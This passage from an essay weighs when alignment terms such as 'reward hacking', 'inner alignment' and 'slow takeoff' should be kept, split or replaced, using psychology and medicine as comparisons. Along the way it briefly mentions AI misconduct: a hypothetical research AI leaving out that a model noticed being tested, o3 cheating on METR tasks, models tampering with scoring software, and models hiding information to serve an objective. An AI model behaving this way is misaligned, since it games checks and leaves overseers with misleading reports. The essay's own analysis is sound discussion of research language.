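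Alignment researchers would find it hard to copy even this much. A journal can refuse a paper that uses the wrong term, but the author can post it on a forum the same day. Liver specialists could apply both definitions to the same patients and count how many changed category, but alignment has no registry of cases for testing a new definition, so its researchers can't say whether 98 per cent or 50 per cent of earlier findings would still apply.

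### Too many names in psychology

Psychology, like alignment, has no body that approves new concepts, so anyone can name a trait and publish a questionnaire for it. "Grit", which Wulff and Mata used as an example of the jangle fallacy, shows how much a newly named trait can overlap with an older one. "Much Ado About Grit", a 2017 meta-analysis by Marcus Credé and colleagues, combined results from 88 samples with 66,807 people. It found a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness after correcting for measurement error. Squaring this correlation gives the variation they share, about 71 per cent.

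The term "grit" wasn't completely redundant with conscientiousness. One part of grit, perseverance of effort, still helped to predict academic performance after Credé and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness. Dropping the term would have removed a duplicate label but also lost this small difference. Researchers could have kept the difference by making a narrower claim about perseverance, without a new name for the whole trait.

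The opposite problem appears in tests of depression. Also in 2017, the psychologist Eiko Fried compared seven widely used depression scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. Forty per cent of them appeared in only one scale, and 12 per cent appeared in all seven. Fried measured the overlap between two scales by dividing the number of symptoms they shared by the number of different symptoms across the two. Two scales with 20 symptoms each that shared 12 would have an overlap of 12 ÷ 28, or 0.43. The average for the seven scales was 0.36.

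The choice of scale can affect what a study appears to show. The Hamilton scale has three questions about insomnia, while the Beck Depression Inventory has one on changes in sleep. A drug that mainly improved sleep could therefore look more effective against depression on the Hamilton scale. Tests of "reward hacking" carry the same risk, because one may count attempts to tamper with scoring software and another may measure how far a proxy reward departs from the true one. A model could improve on the first test and get worse on the second, and both results could be published as findings about reward hacking.

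Psychologists can give two questionnaires to the same people and calculate how strongly the scores correlate. Alignment researchers could run two tests on the same models, but they have far fewer models than psychologists have participants, and many of the models are closely related. A high correlation might show only that newer models do better on both tests. Terms such as "outer alignment" describe an ideal that nobody can yet measure, so there are no scores to compare.

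## When does a stable, imperfect term serve better than a new one?

Alignment researchers have no registry of cases for testing a new definition, so anyone who proposes one has to guess whether it will prevent more confusion than it causes. Much depends on how many later writers will adopt the new terms and how hard readers will find it to connect them with the old ones.

### A break-even calculation

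This calculation is only an illustration and uses invented numbers. Suppose researchers are deciding whether to split a misleading term in two.

- N is the number of future readers.
- p is the share of them whom the old term would mislead.
- m is the number of hours each misled reader would lose.
- q is the adoption share, the fraction of later writers who use the new terms as proposed.
- M is the number of people who already use the old term.
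- t is the number of hours each of them needs to learn the new terms.
- b is the number of hours each future reader needs to connect old texts with new ones.

The split saves time overall if

N·p·q·m > M·t + N·b

Suppose the old term would mislead 20 per cent of 1,000 future readers, and each misled reader would lose five hours. If every later writer used the new terms, readers would save 1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 hours. But if 500 people already use the old term and each needs half an hour to relearn, that would take 250 hours. If each future reader also needs half an hour to connect the old and new texts, that would take another 500. The total is 750 hours, so splitting the old term into new ones saves time overall only if more than 75 per cent of later writers adopt them.

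If bridging notes reduce b from half an hour to six minutes (0.1 hours), the total time required falls to 350 hours and break-even adoption falls to 35 per cent.

As the number of future readers rises, the time that current users spend relearning matters less, but each new reader still has to connect the texts. In this example, the average reader loses one hour because of the old term (0.2 × 5). Even with unlimited readers, the split saves time overall only if adoption exceeds 50 per cent when connecting the texts takes half an hour, or 10 per cent when it takes six minutes. If it takes an hour or more, the split can never save time overall.

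### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all lost hours as equal, but some misunderstandings could lead to bad decisions about safety. In *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, Azarbal imagines an AI that does alignment research and cuts corners. The AI reports that a change improved a model's safety scores, but leaves out that the model also noticed more often that it was being tested. Developers who thought all cheating came from flawed training rewards might correct the rewards and then trust the AI's research too much.

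Suppose one misled reader in 500 makes a mistake that wastes 10,000 hours of other people's work. The average loss per misled reader, m, then rises from 5 hours to 25, and break-even adoption falls to 15 per cent. But new terms can also lead people to misread older papers. If one future reader in 5,000 makes an equally bad mistake as a result, b rises by two hours and break-even adoption goes back up to 55 per cent. Nobody knows how common either kind of mistake is.

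The formula also counts partial adoption as simply a smaller benefit, although partial adoption leaves readers with a mixture of vocabularies. If a share q of new papers uses the new terms, two new papers picked at random will use different vocabularies with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest, at one half, when adoption is 50 per cent. A half-successful proposal may therefore be worse than one that fails completely. The formula overstates the cost when hardly anyone adopts the new terms, because few readers then need to connect them with the old ones.

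Researchers may also change the concept again before most future readers arrive. If they change it after half of those readers have arrived, the first split can save at most 500 hours.

The table shows the adoption needed to break even under each of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Without bridging notes (b = 0.5) | With bridging notes (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 75% | 35% |
| The old term misleads 10 per cent of readers, not 20 | Never pays | 70% |
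| One misled reader in 500 wastes 10,000 hours | 15% | 7% |
| Each reader compares two new papers and loses half an hour if their vocabularies differ | 87% | 59% |
| Researchers change the terms again after half the readers | Never pays | 70% |

Nobody appears to have measured p, m or q for any alignment term, so the formula can't settle a real dispute, but it can help people who disagree about a term find out which of these numbers they disagree about.

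### When to keep an imperfect term

A faulty term does little harm if everyone who uses it knows about the fault. Calling the electron's charge negative is awkward, but physics students learn the convention at the start and rarely draw a wrong conclusion from it later, so p in the formula is close to zero.

The trouble with this argument is that experienced researchers, the people a fault is least likely to mislead, usually decide whether it is harmless. They could check by giving newcomers a passage containing the term and asking what follows from it. Gekker and colleagues recommend similarly testing whether new definitions improve understanding among different audiences.

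A large existing literature is another reason to keep a term, because each change gives readers more texts to connect. But it can also be a reason to make a change early, before the literature grows. If a field waits until it has 1,000 current users instead of 500, the split in the example will take 1,000 hours, and everyone will have to adopt it for the time saved to equal the time spent. The size of the literature therefore supports keeping a term that is already widespread, but not a bad term that a few people introduced last month.

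It can also make sense to wait if a concept is likely to change soon. The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a list drawn up by European and American experts, left out terms that lawmakers or official bodies had not yet defined. The second edition added 13 terms, and four of them, including "AI system" and "deep fake", seem to have been held back from the first. Waiting saved the Council from publishing definitions it would soon have had to replace.

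Almost any concept in a young field might change, though, so this argument could justify keeping every bad term indefinitely. A clearer term may even help researchers see how the concept ought to change. Anyone who wants to wait should be able to name what they are waiting for, such as the result of an experiment or the final text of a law.

New terms also do little good if people are unlikely to use them. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Raemon complained that people were still using "slow" seven years after Raemon had proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. Raemon would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but didn't expect people to keep using words with so many syllables. The post has 223 points on LessWrong, more than any other at the top of the site's terminology page, so plenty of readers seem to have liked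 the complaint, but that doesn't mean they will remember to use different words.

Predictions that nobody will adopt a term can come true because people believe them. Liver specialists adopted "MASLD" quickly, partly because journals required it. Alignment has no journals with that much influence, but a popular course, a large company or an organisation that publishes widely read evaluations could spread a term. Someone who proposes a new term should seek support from a few of them before publishing, since it could decide whether enough people adopt the term to justify the change.

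### When to split a term

The case for a new term is strong when the old one leads readers to the opposite conclusion. "Slow takeoff" does this to people who assume it means advanced AI will arrive later. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that a "slow" takeoff can be ahead of a "fast" one throughout. In a gradual takeoff, AI systems start helping with AI research early, so the next advances come sooner, while in a sudden one little happens until a late breakthrough.

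Some of Raemon's readers defended the word. They took "fast" to describe the slope of a curve, so that a gentle rise is slower than a steep one, whenever each begins. The objection has some force, because almost any short phrase will mislead somebody. But officials may have to decide how soon to prepare, and a term that leads them to the opposite conclusion does more damage than one that confuses people who already know the debate.

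Splitting a term is also worth considering when it covers problems that need different remedies. Azarbal's two kinds of reward hacking are an example, because correcting the training rewards will not stop cheating that has another cause. People then have a reason to remember the new terms, as doctors did when a new name for a fungus marked a difference in how dangerous the fungus was.

People often have to describe a problem before they know its cause. METR could see that o3 was cheating, but couldn't inspect its training. If the only terms available had named causes, METR would have had to guess or say nothing. Doctors use "fever" for the same reason, although infections and autoimmune diseases both cause fevers and need different treatment. A good split of a term therefore leaves people with a word for what they can observe. "Task gaming" is such a word, since people can recognise it from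 behaviour alone.

*Against jargon* lists questions to ask before coining a term, including whether people are likely to build on the concept and whether the term would cause trouble with a wider audience. Anyone proposing to split a term should also ask what will happen to the papers that use the old word. If the old word gets a narrower meaning, some of those papers will become misleading.

### Tabooing, qualifiers and bridging notes

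People can often avoid the problems a misleading term causes without replacing it. Avoiding a word within one discussion doesn't affect people outside it, as long as nobody turns the replacement into another term. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), an article for students on an alignment course, says there is no strict consensus on which name belongs to which idea, and explains only how the course uses the words. BlueDot Impact, which runs the course, calls "artificial general intelligence" a notoriously contentious term and suggests avoiding arguments about it by discussing particular properties of AI systems.

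Tabooing a word works especially well when a number can replace it. Davidson's forecasting work on takeoff drops the terms "slow" and "fast". One forum writer suggested naming the unit of time in which the speaker expects to measure the change, as in "days-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". These phrases are easy to understand without a definition, though people still have to say when takeoff begins and what counts as its end.

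A description of an abstract concept can be too long to replace a term. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, Turner offers a 33-word description as an alternative to thinking of something as "utility". A careful reader might work through it once, but it would be impractical to repeat throughout a paper. Descriptions are also hard to search for, because different authors will phrase them differently.

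A qualifier narrows an existing term without replacing it, as in "preference alignment". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for policy readers by the American policy research institute CSIS, does the same with "misalignment". It uses "strategic or agentic misalignment" for cases such as a model that hides information because doing so serves an objective. It separates these from "persistent malign objectives", meaning lasting aims that are incompatible with human safety or control, and adds that studies haven't shown that any deployed frontier model has one. An official who reads this is less likely to mistake a model that exploits a loophole for one whose objective is to harm people.

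People often leave qualifiers out. A newspaper will shorten "strategic misalignment" to "misalignment", and researchers do the same in conversation. Qualifiers can also multiply as quickly as new terms. "Product alignment" and "preference alignment" share a familiar word, but a reader still has to learn how they differ.

Writers can also mark which definition they mean. One forum writer proposed that the first use of a term in any document should include a pointer to a definition, much like a citation. For example, a paper could say "inner alignment (2019 sense)", or add the year as a subscript. The year shows readers that the term has had other meanings, which an ordinary definition may not. However, subscripts are lost when text is read aloud, and the method fails if a writer cites one definition and then argues from another.

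Bridging notes probably give the most benefit for the effort of all these methods, and they can be short. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes using *anbao* for security. It suggests that writers introduce the new term for "information security" in brackets after the familiar one. Readers who know only the old term can then follow at once, and a search for either term will find their paper.

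An alignment paper needs slightly more, because its terms rarely match exactly. A 32-word note might read: "We use 'goal misgeneralization' for what Koch and Langosco called 'objective robustness failure' in 2021. Unlike 'inner misalignment' in its 2019 sense, it doesn't require a system that runs its own search." Writing such notes for 40 papers, at 15 minutes each, would take ten hours, while reducing b from 0.5 to 0.1 would save 1,000 readers 400 hours.

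A note on how two terms relate can be wrong, and authors may disagree about the relation. The two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization differ on whether it includes mesa-optimization. An author who copied either view into a note without mentioning the other would make the relation look more settled than it is. It is safer to describe how the terms relate in the author's own paper than across the field.

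Notes on terminology also need to be where people will see them. METR explained its loose use of "reward hacking" in a footnote, which Rogero left out when repeating METR's figures. The abstract is a better place because search engines index it and most people read it first. Keywords can help too. Skalse and colleagues listed both "reward gaming" and "reward hacking" for their conference paper, so a search for either term should find it, but they don't explain that other writers had used "reward gaming" more narrowly.

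### What existing glossaries record

A glossary could replace many bridging notes, but only if it includes meanings that people have stopped using, because someone reading a 2019 paper needs to know what its terms meant then. Most glossaries of AI terms concentrate on current meanings.

Some glossaries record disagreement. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes a glossary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled from standards, academic papers, dictionaries and other sources. Of its 511 terms, 218 (about 43 per cent) have at least two definitions. Each entry has room for five definitions, as well as legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes. The compilers say they do not want to declare one meaning correct.

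That design suits overloaded terms, but it has no separate column for superseded meanings. An editor could put them in the notes. Otherwise, a reader who saw two definitions side by side couldn't tell whether they were competing or one had replaced the other. The compilers also admit that when they couldn't find a written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one, which could lead readers to treat slightly different terms as synonyms.

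Other reference works have the same gap. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* usefully notes that "artificial general intelligence" is a synonym of "human-level AI" only for some meanings of the second term, but it doesn't give a history of either. PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article on inner alignment presents several framings of the concept as alternatives with different uses in research. One is about whether a failure comes from the reward or from the training method, and another is about whether the AI's internal goals match human values. The University of Edinburgh's *BSL AI Glossary*, which explains terms in British Sign Language, gives one broad definition of "AI alignment", as keeping a system's behaviour consistent with human goals, values and safety requirements. A student who learned only that definition wouldn't know that some researchers mean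 something much narrower.

The EU-U.S. list comes closer to recording changes. Its second edition amended 24 of the 65 definitions in the first, and an annex names all 24. But the second edition prints only the new wording, so a reader has to find the first to see what changed. The Alignment Forum's *R:A-Z Glossary* keeps dated versions of its whole text in a revision history, but a reader who wants to know what one word meant in 2020 may have to search through many versions, and most won't think to look.

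Readers of older alignment papers need an entry that gives each meaning of a term with its dates and explains what goes wrong if they pick the wrong one, but none of these works appears to offer this. For "inner alignment", the entry would include the 2019 definition, the looser meaning that forum writers were using by 2021, and the description in *AI Deception*, which compares the system's objective with the intended objective rather than the training objective. It would also explain that the 2019 definition is the only one of the three under which "inner alignment" implies nothing about whether the training objective was right.

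Official glossaries can also entrench a disputed idea. The second edition of the EU-U.S. list defines reinforcement learning partly as learning from feedback "with the aim of maximizing the received reward", and calls the reward function "an abstract representation of the system's goal". Turner objects that the word "reward" leads people to assume exactly this, that maximizing reward is the system's goal. The definition may be harmless to someone who only wants to know what reinforcement learning is, but an official could take it as evidence that trained systems want reward. A glossary entry for a disputed term should mention the dispute.

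Feedback may not reveal such problems. When the EU-U.S. experts asked for comments on the first edition, they received 34 contributions, but 24 of the 65 terms drew no comments. The experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus on those terms, though it could equally mean that few respondents had checked them.

Somebody also has to maintain a glossary after the initial enthusiasm fades. NIST's *Glossary* was still a beta spreadsheet in July 2026, more than three years after its release, with a final version due "at a later date". Gekker and colleagues advise planning for upkeep from the start and focusing on confusion that has serious consequences. An alignment glossary could begin with ten badly overloaded terms, since one that covered 500 and went out of date would give readers superseded meanings.

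Lists of plain replacements for technical terms need particular care. A commenter on *When you shouldn't use EA jargon and how to avoid it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that such lists often replace a term with a phrase that misses an important distinction. Replacing every use of "inner misalignment" with "goal misgeneralization" would be such a mistake, because "inner misalignment" in its narrow sense applies only to models that perform an internal search.

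### Four disputed terms

"Inner alignment" is a good candidate for keeping. Many papers use it, and researchers already call the failure that its loose sense describes "goal misgeneralization", so splitting the term again would not add a distinction. Writers can specify the narrow sense by saying that they mean a mesa-optimizer's objective, and can use "goal misgeneralization" for the loose sense, with a note on the connection. The concept may also change as researchers learn to read the goals inside AI models, which is a reason to wait before renaming it.

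People could still disagree about which sense should keep the familiar name. Those who expect future systems to run internal searches will want a short, recognised term for that danger, while those who doubt that the distinction matters may prefer to follow most readers' usage, even though it departs from the term's meaning in the 2019 paper.

The case for splitting a term is strongest for "reward hacking", because its two main meanings call for different remedies. But Azarbal's proposal would also narrow the old term, which would change the apparent meaning of many existing papers. It would be safer to keep "reward hacking" as the general term and add "task gaming" or "misspecified-reward exploitation" when the writer knows which applies. De Hoog and colleagues similarly asked laboratories to report a fungus's wider group along with its species.

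Azarbal could reply that this leaves the word "reward" in the general term, where it will keep suggesting that training rewards caused the cheating. This objection is reasonable, and its strength depends on how often the word misleads people about the cause. Researchers may also prefer Turner's division or the one in *AI Finds A Way*. Laidlaw was still presenting a new formal definition in 2025, so the concept has not settled, and making any one division official yet would be risky.

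"Slow takeoff" should be the easiest of the four to replace, because the alternatives take almost no time to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 500 current users and 1,000 future readers each need one minute to learn that "gradual takeoff" means the same thing, which adds up to 25 hours. If "slow" would mislead a fifth of the future readers and each would lose half an hour, the change saves as much time as it takes once a quarter of later writers adopt it.

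The main obstacles are habit and doubt about which replacement to choose. One forum writer thought that "smooth" and "gradual" had already picked up associations with the steady improvement of chatbots, which may have nothing to do with how takeoff happens. Another thought the matter affected only people arguing on LessWrong, because most of them had come to expect a slow takeoff anyway. Raemon feared that officials would also hear the term and misunderstand it. Writers who are unsure can avoid the question by giving dates, such as "from about 2028 to 2032", which officials will probably find more useful than any adjective.

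"Alignment" itself is probably too widespread to replace. It appears in the names of courses and research teams, and companies have a commercial reason to keep using it. The realistic choice is to add qualifiers and, as Jha and colleagues recommend, say what should be aligned with what. Readers are less likely to mistake a report that a model has become "better aligned with users' instructions" for progress against an AI takeover than a report that calls the model "better aligned".

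plex and others who want to preserve the original meaning might consider this a surrender, since the unqualified word would then belong to the companies. Their case depends on the expensive mistakes that the simple calculation leaves out. If a government relaxed its precautions because it heard that researchers were solving "alignment", the cost could exceed any amount of time spent relearning words, and even a small chance of preventing that would justify a new name. Someone who agrees about the danger could still oppose the new name, on the grounds that companies would adopt it as soon as it became respectable and the government would be no better informed.
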